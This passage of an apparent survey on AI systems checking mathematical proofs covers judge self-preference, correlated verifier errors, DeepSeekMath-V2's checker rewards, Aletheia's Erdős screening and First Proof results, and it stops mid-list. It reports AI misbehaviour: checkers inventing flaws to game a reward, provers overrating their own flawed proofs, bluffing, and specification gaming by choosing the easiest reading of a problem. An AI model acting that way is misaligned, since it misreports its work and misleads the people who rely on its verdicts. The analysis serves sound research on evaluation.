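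Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether models prefer their own wrong answers to those of other models. In earlier experiments, a judge model chose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the rate at which judges chose these substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Llama 4 Scout, for example, favoured its own wrong answers to reading questions 35.3% of the time, but this was only 6.5 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers.

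For answers to open-ended requests, the remaining preference grew with model size. It was absent in the three smallest Qwen2.5 models but reached 4.9 points in the 7B model, 9.2 in the 14B and 11.9 in the 32B. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, also found that models favour their own answers more when those answers are wrong. A general preference for their own style would not explain that difference.

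Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to the judge's uncertainty on questions it can't answer. But their test can't fully separate uncertainty from shared mistakes, because the third model may have given the same wrong answer as the judge. A judge confident in that answer would choose it regardless of which model wrote it.

### Training data, familiar reasoning and missing knowledge

A checker may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to find it. In that case, it should miss the error regardless of who made it, and a checker from another company will do no better unless it knows more. The trivia results and most of the apparent self-preference fit this explanation. But a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted GPT-4o's answer to the problem about primes, because Qwen had already solved that problem correctly. Similarly, Kong and colleagues found that a model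 checking real proofs can overlook a kind of error that it rarely makes itself.

A checker may instead know enough but *favour reasoning like its own*. The link between similar solutions and wrong acceptances supports this explanation. The self-preference that remains in larger models after Roytburg and colleagues' correction also supports it. If this explanation is right, a checker that reasons differently should help even if it is no better at solving problems.

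Shared training data could give models from different companies the same false information, or the same tendency to skip a condition in a theorem. The agreement among accurate models from different companies is consistent with this, but none of these studies varied what two models had in common and measured whether their shared errors changed. The agreement could also arise because the same few questions are difficult for capable models.

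Tsui provides more direct evidence that training data affects how models treat their own errors. Ordinary training examples almost never contain words such as "wait" that mark a correction, while examples in two collections written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Training on just 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. These findings concern the general habit of correcting errors and don't show where models get the specific mistakes they share.

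### Several models as critics

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a model's promising argument, then reading the argument critically. The objections often save time. But the models' errors aren't independent, so Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Shared errors weaken critics' agreement that a proof is correct much more than they weaken critics' objections. An objection gives the reader a specific step to examine, however many other models overlooked it. Agreement is useful only if at least one critic would probably have noticed a flaw. If three critics each miss 30% of flaws, all three together miss 2.7% when their errors are independent, but 30% when they all miss the same flaws.

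*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that further checks become less useful because the errors that survive the first checks are mostly the ones that checkers find hard to detect. Suppose each check catches 90% of one half of the errors and 10% of the other half. The first check catches 50% of all errors, but the second catches only 18% of those left. After five checks, about 30% of the errors remain, compared with 3% if every check caught half of what was left.

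Idrissi worries that AI-written proofs may slip in an extra hypothesis, or use a theorem where it doesn't apply, among many sensible steps. If several models tend to accept such a step, adding more of them as critics will not help much.

### When a checker can solve the problem again

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same problems, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step reasoning. The models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they miss small errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit marking criteria improve their accuracy, which suggests that some of their mistakes come from lacking a clear standard.

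Even this result comes from tasks where checking is easier than it is for proofs. If the answer is a number, a checker can solve the problem again and compare answers without following the argument. A theorem's statement already gives the result, and proving it again doesn't show whether the given proof is valid. Studies that score solutions by their final answers also count a flawed argument as correct if it reaches the right number, so a checker that rejects it for the flaw is marked wrong.

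*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that removed this shortcut. The researchers damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to school mathematics problems but kept the right answer. Some solutions had a step missing or their steps in the wrong order, some relied on a fact that was no longer in the question, and some were circular. Nine models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. GPT-5 marked down only 51.6% of the damaged solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best checker, marked down 83.4%. When the answer was wrong as well, every model marked down at least 97.4%.

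In one problem, a set of 60 toy vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. A circular solution justifies the answer, 20, by citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. In four smaller open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activations for the correct answer with those for a wrong one. The models' verdict on the same written reasoning often changed, so the answer itself was influencing their judgement of the steps.

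Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people on the easier problems, who solved 80.8% of them and marked down 74.5% of the damaged solutions. The difference between these two rates was much smaller than for most of the models. People spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading damaged solutions than when solving.

Some of the models' "errors" may reflect a more lenient standard. Models did worst on solutions with a missing step, and people were close to chance on those too. The instructions told graders to mark these solutions down, but a reader can often fill such a gap in a school problem at once, so accepting the solution is reasonable by the standards of ordinary mathematical writing. Accepting a circular solution is not reasonable by those standards. Models caught most of the circular solutions, but the flaws were meant to be trivial, and a circular step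 in a research proof can be much harder to see.

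## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a checker alongside the prover

Most of the checkers discussed so far were general-purpose models, not trained specifically to judge proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a checker trained for that task, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. The system writes olympiad proofs in ordinary prose, and its prover learns from the checker's scores. Shao and colleagues argue that models lacked a generation–verification gap for prose proofs, since they often called flawed proofs valid. They wanted to create such a gap and maintain it as the prover improved.

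### Training the checker

The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The checker must list the flaws in a proof and give it one of these scores without seeing a reference solution.

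The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output earns a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If the experts' score is s and the checker's is s′, the reward is

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. A checker that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof earns 0.5.

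This reward has a loophole, because a checker can give a flawed proof the right score and justify it with a flaw that doesn't exist. To close it, experts rated the checker's lists of flaws, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict the ratings. Its rating of a list, R_meta, became a third factor in the checker's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The meta-verifier only has to confirm reported flaws, which is easier than finding them. Its average rating of the checker's lists of flaws rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the checker's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward for this improvement, so the rise is weaker evidence that the lists got better.

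### Rewarding the prover

The prover could simply have earned the checker's score for each proof. But when it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate checker easily found flaws. The team therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z)

Here R_Y = s is the checker's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's score for its own proof, and Z is the prover's written assessment. The table gives the reward for some combinations, assuming the output is correctly formatted and the meta-verifier's rating is 1.

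| Checker's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When the checker's verdict is right, a prover that can't prove a theorem gets a higher reward for labeling its proof flawed than for labeling it correct. But if the checker misses a fatal flaw, a prover that labels the proof correct gets the full reward, while one that reports the flaw gets only 0.76.

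### Why progress in proving erodes the advantage

Training a prover against a checker removes the errors the checker catches but not those it misses. Suppose a prover writes 1,000 proofs, 600 of them valid and 400 flawed. The checker catches 95% of the 300 proofs with plain flaws and 20% of the 100 with subtle flaws, so its TNR is 76%. Suppose training then turns nine-tenths of the plainly flawed proofs into valid ones. That leaves 30 proofs with plain flaws and all 100 with subtle ones.

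The checker hasn't changed, but it now rejects only 37% of flawed proofs (its TNR). Assuming it accepts every valid proof, filtering with it used to raise the share of valid proofs from 60% to 86%, and now raises it from 87% to 91%. The reward also does little to discourage the remaining flaws, because the checker accepts four in five subtly flawed proofs.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found a similar pattern in school mathematics. A fixed checker, gpt-4o-mini, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 55% of those from the 14B model. However, the study compared separate models rather than following one through training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning, notes that nobody has directly measured how often a model in training produces errors its checker can be made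 to accept.

DeepSeek's remedy was to retrain the checker on the prover's new proofs. Expert labels were slow to produce, so in the last two rounds the team labelled these proofs automatically:

1. The checker examines each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each report of a flaw m times, and a majority has to confirm it.
3. If at least k confirmed reports give the lowest score that any report gave, that score becomes the label. If no reported flaw survives, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

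If each pass independently has a 5% chance of detecting a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 passes detects it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Training on the resulting label teaches the checker to find in one pass flaws that previously took many, so extra computation can restore some of the checker's advantage.

The method works only for flaws that the checker sometimes detects. If each pass has a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting a flaw, there is a 94% chance that all 64 passes miss it. The proof then gets a label of 1, and training teaches the checker to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

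### Contest results

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which takes 4,096 checks before any revision. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the checker's reports and writes a revised proof for each pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks. By this stage, a single model both writes and checks the proofs.

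Experts graded the system's best proof of each problem. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for 83.3% of the points, and earned 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. The problems from the two 2024 contests were public well before the system's release, so its training data may have included solutions.

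The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a trained checker can improve a prover's output. It doesn't show that checking takes less computation than proving, because the system runs 64 checks for every proof it writes. The grades also don't show how many valid proofs the checker rejected.

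In some of its other experiments, the team scored the proofs with its own checker, so the scores don't reflect errors the checker misses. Rajput and colleagues found such scores misleading when they repeatedly trained a small model on a stronger model's corrections of answers a checker had rejected. The checker's estimate of the share of final answers that were wrong stayed at about 3% throughout training, while the true share ranged from 14% to 32%.

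### Accepting a proof only if every pass does

Under *pessimistic verification*, a proof must pass every check. This helps when each check has only a small chance of detecting a flaw. Suppose a flawed proof gets eight independent checks, each with a 30% chance of detecting the flaw. A majority of the checks will reject the proof only 6% of the time, but at least one will reject it 94% of the time. The rule also rejects more valid proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a valid proof 2% of the time, at least one of the eight will reject it 15% of the time.

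*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* compares several versions of the rule and finds that majority voting barely helps. The most efficient version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops at the first error. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, it raised GPT-5-mini's TNR from about 66% to 82% and lowered its TPR from 92% to 85%.

Some of that loss in TPR comes from mistakes by the human graders. The researchers reviewed 20 solutions that graders had marked correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected. GPT-5-mini had found a critical error in ten and a minor error in six, and its objections to the other four were baseless. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A strict rule is therefore much more useful when the checker's objections are usually sound.

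Extra passes also help less when they tend to miss the same flaws. In an example from *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, half the proofs are valid and always pass. Each pass accepts 30% of the flawed ones, and different passes' verdicts on the same flawed proof have a correlation of 0.3. After ten passes, 1.8% of the accepted proofs are flawed. If the passes were independent, that share would be six in a million.

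*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found such repeated misses with real proofs. In three trials on 21 proofs, ordinary checkers, including GPT-5.4, kept accepting the same invalid ones. The study's agent, which applies a strict procedure to individual steps, found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. A different checking method thus caught errors that repeated checks had missed, although 21 proofs is a very small sample.

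### AdvancedMathBench's checker-training experiment

Kong and colleagues trained the checker that scores the proving half of AdvancedMathBench, and tested what each part of the training contributed. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the weaker checkers in their benchmark, and tested each version on 94 proofs not used in training. The last column gives d′, the measure introduced earlier of how well a checker tells valid proofs from invalid ones, regardless of how strict it is.

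| Checker | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 0.75 |
| Reward for the right verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 0.85 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 1.00 |
| + more expert-marked proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 | 1.01 |
| + repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 1.63 |
| + eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 1.86 |
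| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0 | 75.8 | 69.9 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 | 1.18 |

Rewarding only the verdict mostly made the checker stricter. Training on additional expert-marked proofs, which were mainly invalid, made it stricter still. The largest improvement came from about 1,200 repaired proofs. The team had models correct flawed proofs using experts' suggestions, then kept the results that strong models such as GPT-5.5 accepted. Requiring eight passes then raised the true negative rate by eight points and lowered the true positive rate by two.

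The trained checker outperformed GPT-5.5-xhigh even with a single pass, so its lead doesn't depend on the extra computation. Small models may also start closer to the leading ones than expected for their size. Naik and colleagues found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading models at judging contest proofs, though up to 25% less consistent.

The experiment still favours the trained checker, which gets a reference solution and may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. With only 94 test proofs, the eight-point rise in TNR represents fewer than eight proofs. The result shows that a small model can learn to apply these experts' standard to this kind of proof, but it is weaker evidence that the model could do the same in an unfamiliar field.

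### Does training improve mathematical judgement?

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reported a less encouraging result in the same month as DeepSeekMath-V2. They trained two Qwen3 models on human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding them only for reaching the right verdict. On 204 contest proofs, the precision of the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from 22.9% to 54.0%, and it still accepted 95% of the valid proofs. But without this training, the same model did about as well when given a stricter prompt, with a precision of 57.6% and 87% of the valid proofs accepted.

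They also tested the checker on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half the solutions had the right answer and half had a wrong one. A solution with a wrong answer can't be valid, so accepting one is always a mistake. Precision rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the variation between runs. After training, the checker was about a quarter as likely to accept a solution, whether its answer was right or wrong.

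Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the checker learned to recognise poor proof style, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated, but did not get better at judging the mathematics. The training data makes shortcuts like this easy to learn. Mahdavi's team wrote a rule that rejects any proof about a triangle and accepts other proofs only if they contain a row of three hyphens, which OpenAI's models often put between sections. The rule correctly judged 65% of the proofs in the corpus's test set, more than GPT-4.1 did.

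Their interpretation is plausible, but noticing a missing justification is also part of checking a proof. They trained two fairly small models on only about 3,000 proofs with imperfect labels, and they expect harder proofs and longer training to help. Kong and colleagues' experiment supports both points. Rewarding only verdicts again raised d′ little, while rewarding the reasons and adding repaired proofs raised it much more. But Kong and colleagues did not test their checker on final answers, so it could still be relying partly on style. *ProofVerifier* (2026) tries to make shortcuts less useful by training on proofs from many sources, prompts and provers.

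### A successor at the 2026 olympiad

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built on DeepSeek's method in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). They kept most of the reward design but removed the self-assessment part. At the 2026 IMO their system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. Two trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. It accepted proofs of four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. For the other two problems it submitted its highest-ranked proofs, which earned one point each.

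The team tested this rule and looser ones on 300 difficult proofs. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the reference verdicts.

| Favourable verdicts required | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 31 |
| At least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 55 |
| At least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 72 |

The strictest rule has the lowest balanced F1, but it suits a system that can keep trying, because accepting an invalid proof ends the search while rejecting a valid one only delays it. The system can also still submit a rejected proof if it finds nothing better. A mathematician who wants to know whether one particular proof is valid would learn little from a checker that rejects four out of five valid proofs.

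The 16 verdicts were useful partly because the two models missed different errors. Used alone, one model accepted eight invalid proofs, six of which the other rejected. Of the 25 proofs that the full panel accepted, the jury gave 23 full marks and one 6 points out of 7. The remaining proof, which got 0, relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Each model had accepted it on all eight passes, and so had the original Nemotron model from which the team trained them. The jury's models, which came from other companies, rejected it.

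## Screening 700 Erdős problems: what a checker lets through

The best systems now solve most olympiad problems, all of which have known solutions. On open problems most attempts fail, so a checker has to pick out a few valid proofs from many flawed ones. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Mathematicians then graded the answers Aletheia's own checker had approved.

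### How Aletheia proves and checks

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent with three parts that each call Google's Gemini model. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier judges it and a Reviser changes it. The cycle repeats until the Verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit on attempts. All three parts work in ordinary mathematical prose, and Aletheia can search the web for published results.

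The team made checking a separate step because the model then found flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest it may miss them because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. Tsui similarly found that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply.

But the loop stops at the first approval, so every flawed attempt gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of flawed proofs and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five flawed proofs for the same problem is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

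### What the mathematicians found

Aletheia returned solutions to 212 of the 700 problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how experts judged them. Twelve were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The table shows the verdicts on the other 200.

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
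| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Some of the 137 rejections may be wrong. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly to narrow the pool before specialists examined what was left.

The checker was a useful filter because it left the mathematicians 212 solutions to read instead of 700. They graded only the solutions it approved, so the results don't show how many valid proofs it rejected. But it often approved flawed ones. Leaving aside the ambiguous cases, at most 625 problems (137 + 488) ended without a valid proof, and the checker approved a flawed proof for 137 of them, or 22%. The rate for each reading of a proof would be lower if Aletheia usually made several attempts at a problem.

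Even some of the 13 good solutions contained errors that people had to correct. One solution, on distances between points in the plane, cited a 1992 theorem that the team could not find. The argument still works with a similar theorem from 1998, which has different exponents.

Gemini Deep Think, using the same underlying model as Aletheia and about twice the computation, solved 8 of the 13 problems. This suggests Aletheia's design helped, but the comparison favours Aletheia because the team chose the problems from the ones Aletheia had solved.

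### Correct proofs of unintended statements

When a problem was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would have seen at once that Erdős meant something else. Feng and colleagues compare this to *specification gaming*, in which an AI system satisfies the literal wording of its task but not the purpose. A checker that tests only whether an argument proves the statement as written should accept such a proof. To reject the proof, the checker would have to test it against the intended meaning of the problem.

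One of the 13 solutions shows how fine the distinction can be. Erdős asked whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, there must be one at nearly n different distances from the others. Aletheia answered no, with a construction that takes a few minutes to check. It put half the points on each of two perpendicular lines, in mirror pairs on either side of the crossing. Any point on one line is equally far from both points in each pair on the other line, so those n/2 points give only n/4 different distances. The other points on its own line give fewer than n/2, so the total is less than 3n/4. The distances from the crossing are powers of 3 on one line and powers of 2 on the other, which keeps any four points from lying on a circle.

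Erdős also posed the same question elsewhere with the extra condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this construction. Aletheia tried that version too and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count the problem as only partly solved, although the construction answers the question as it appears in the database.

In another case, Aletheia correctly solved a problem about infinite graphs as the database stated it, but the statement omitted a condition on the number of vertices. The team learned this only after consulting outside experts. The database had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own question. Writing a problem in a formal language doesn't remove this risk, because the formal statement may also differ from the intended one.

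### New solutions and old ones

Only four of the 13 solutions appear to be new, and two of those answer just one part of a multi-part problem. For five others, Aletheia found that the answer was already in print. It worked out the remaining four itself, but people later found earlier solutions.

After the study appeared, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that one of Aletheia's constructions matched a comment van Doorn had posted under a related problem in November 2025. The team then reclassified that solution, but the study's abstract still gives an older count of five new solutions and eight already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, repeats that count.

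Another solved problem, from 1980, turned out to be nearly identical to a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the Erdős problems that AI solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. Feng and colleagues largely agree, concluding that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Their experts thought none of the four new solutions would merit a research paper on its own, though one led to a more general result that did.

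### Why a good checker can accept mostly wrong proofs

A checker that makes few errors can still accept more wrong proofs than correct ones if most of the proofs it reads are wrong. The *base rate* is the share of proofs that are correct before any checking. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and a checker accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 2,000 proofs, 100 are correct, and the checker accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 380 of the 1,900 wrong proofs. Of the 475 accepted proofs, 95 are correct, or one in five.

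The same checker looks much better on a balanced benchmark. Given 100 correct and 100 wrong proofs, it accepts 95 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so 83% of the proofs it accepts are correct. Its balanced F1 is 87 in both cases, because that score doesn't depend on the mix of correct and wrong proofs. None of the eleven models scored that high on AdvancedMathBench.

The earlier formula for precision becomes simpler when written with odds, the number of correct proofs for each wrong one:

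odds after acceptance = odds before × TPR / (1 − TNR)

When this checker accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is correct are multiplied by 95/20, or 4.75. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 4 after acceptance. The table compares this checker with one that accepts only 1% of wrong proofs.

| Base rate | Accepted proofs that are correct, TNR 80% | Accepted proofs that are correct, TNR 99% |
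|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 99% |
| 20% | 54% | 96% |
| 10% | 35% | 91% |
| 5% | 20% | 83% |
| 1% | 5% | 49% |

At a base rate of 5%, a checker with the same TPR could accept only about 0.6% of wrong proofs if nine in ten of its accepted proofs are to be correct. A benchmark with 100 wrong proofs is too small to confirm a rate that low. A checker that accepts 2% of wrong proofs would still reject all 100 about 13% of the time, even though only 71% of the proofs it accepted at that base rate would be correct.

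Aletheia's accuracy varies across problem sets as this calculation predicts. On a set of 30 olympiad-level problems, it returned 29 solutions, which scored 98.3%. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. On the Erdős problems, 31.5% of its answers were correct, even counting correct answers to unintended questions. Feng and colleagues note that the model used for the Erdős run was substantially weaker than their January 2026 model, so the base rate may not explain the whole difference.

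A difference in the share of candidate proofs that were valid could explain most of the gap between the results on the Erdős problems and on the doctoral exercises. Suppose 10% of Aletheia's Erdős candidates were valid, and its checker accepted 95% of valid proofs and 23% of flawed ones. It would then have approved 30% of the candidates, and 31.5% of those would have been valid, as actually happened. If half the candidates had been valid, 81% of the approved ones would have been valid, close to the result on the doctoral exercises. Other combinations of rates also fit the Erdős figures, so this is only an illustration.

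### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on ten questions that came from their own research and had no published solutions. Each question had a human proof of about five pages or less. They posed the questions on 5 February 2026 and released the answers on 13 February. They set no formal grading scheme and did not intend the questions as a benchmark.

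Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that when the organisers tried some models themselves, the models confidently offered proofs of all ten problems, but only those of Problems 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof of Problem 9 already existed.

OpenAI attempted all ten problems with an unreleased model, and Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia. The table combines OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which draws on expert feedback, with the expert verdicts in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Some of DeepMind's experts had ties to Google.

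| Problem | OpenAI | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No claim | No answer | No answer |
| 2 | Judged incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | No claim | No answer | No answer |
| 4 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | Probably correct | Correct | Misread the problem |
| 6 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
| 7 | No claim | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | No claim | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
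| 9 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |

OpenAI's proof of Problem 2 was wrong, but its researchers at first thought it was likely correct. They changed their minds within a week, after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the proof. As part of OpenAI's review process, staff had asked the model to clarify some proofs after experts commented, chosen the best of several attempts at some problems, and had the model and ChatGPT exchange drafts, partly to verify them. The company doesn't say which of these steps it used for Problem 2.

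DeepMind reported that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, counting the better of two answers to each, which the team chose using its own expertise. Experts accepted nine of the 12 answers, or 75%, if the split vote on Problem 8 counts as acceptance. This rate is much higher than on the Erdős problems, but both versions of Aletheia had improved since the Erdős screening, and 12 answers are too few for a precise estimate.

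The flawed proof of Problem 7 had passed two checks. After Aletheia's own Verifier approved it, DeepMind gave it to Gemini to check every line and label the proof correct, fixable or wrong. Gemini labeled it fixable and revised it, but the revised proof was still fatally flawed. It used a multiplication rule for the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without showing that the space met the finiteness conditions the rule requires. Problem 7 also took about ten times more computation than the team had seen before, partly because Aletheia needed more rounds before its Verifier approved a proof. More rounds give a checker more chances to approve a flawed proof.

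None of the seven experts who assessed the proof for Problem 8 found an error, but two considered it incomplete. Their main concern was a step that smooths a surface near its corners and then has to extend the smoothing along its edges. The other five thought the proof needed only minor revision of the kind normal in peer review. Human specialists can therefore also disagree about how much a proof has to spell out, which was the issue in most of GPT-5.5-xhigh's mistakes on AdvancedMathBench.

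### The second round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, run in late May and June 2026. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times, were tested on ten new problems. At least two specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it.

A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees were unsure whether an error or gap was minor, the organisers told them to ask whether a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone having to review the correction.

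| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil has no result for one problem because of a technical fault, and Momus also had technical trouble during its run.

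Referees repeatedly found solutions that covered the routine parts in great detail and rushed through the hardest step. In one proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a result essentially equivalent to the theorem it was proving, and cited an earlier paper by the problem's author that doesn't contain that result. In another, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint.

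One of ProofCouncil's solutions relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but found only some ideas for one. As in the earlier example of a proof with one very large gap, they would have had to prove the hardest step themselves to check the solution.

The Erdős study tested a system from December 2025, and the first round of First Proof tested systems from early 2026. Provers have since improved greatly, and by October 2026 OpenAI was releasing manuscripts on hundreds of open problems. Better provers raise the base rate of correct proofs, which makes a checker's approval more informative even if the checker stays the same. But this assumes the checker detects the new prover's errors as well as the old one's, and that researchers don't move to harder problems, where the base rate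 is lower again.

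## Manuscripts that passed AI review and still held errors

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. The manuscripts had received very uneven checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete formal proofs in Lean for 42% of the results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's caution that results without a formal proof might contain errors and that the level of verification varied. Shurui Liu of Stanford estimates in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that about half were unverified at release.

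### Three withdrawals and fourteen repairs

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and an outdated citation among the changes. An OpenAI spokesperson described the work as iterative and said the company corrects errors where it can and otherwise withdraws the paper. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier research.

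An error in one manuscript can invalidate others in the same release that rely on it. Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The 62-page manuscript on this problem depends on two other new results from the release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90% chance of being valid, the chance that all three were valid would be 73%. A checker that reads only the main manuscript can't detect an error in the other two.

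The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. That figure includes only manuscripts in which somebody found a problem within a few days, so it is a poor estimate of how many contain one. Researchers who examined eleven OpenAI preprints with a tool called OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven.

### How OSVerify separates finding errors from confirming them

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed OSVerify for experts who have more candidate proofs than they can read. One agent proposes errors and another validates them:

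1. The proposer reads the whole proof and lists specific errors it may contain.
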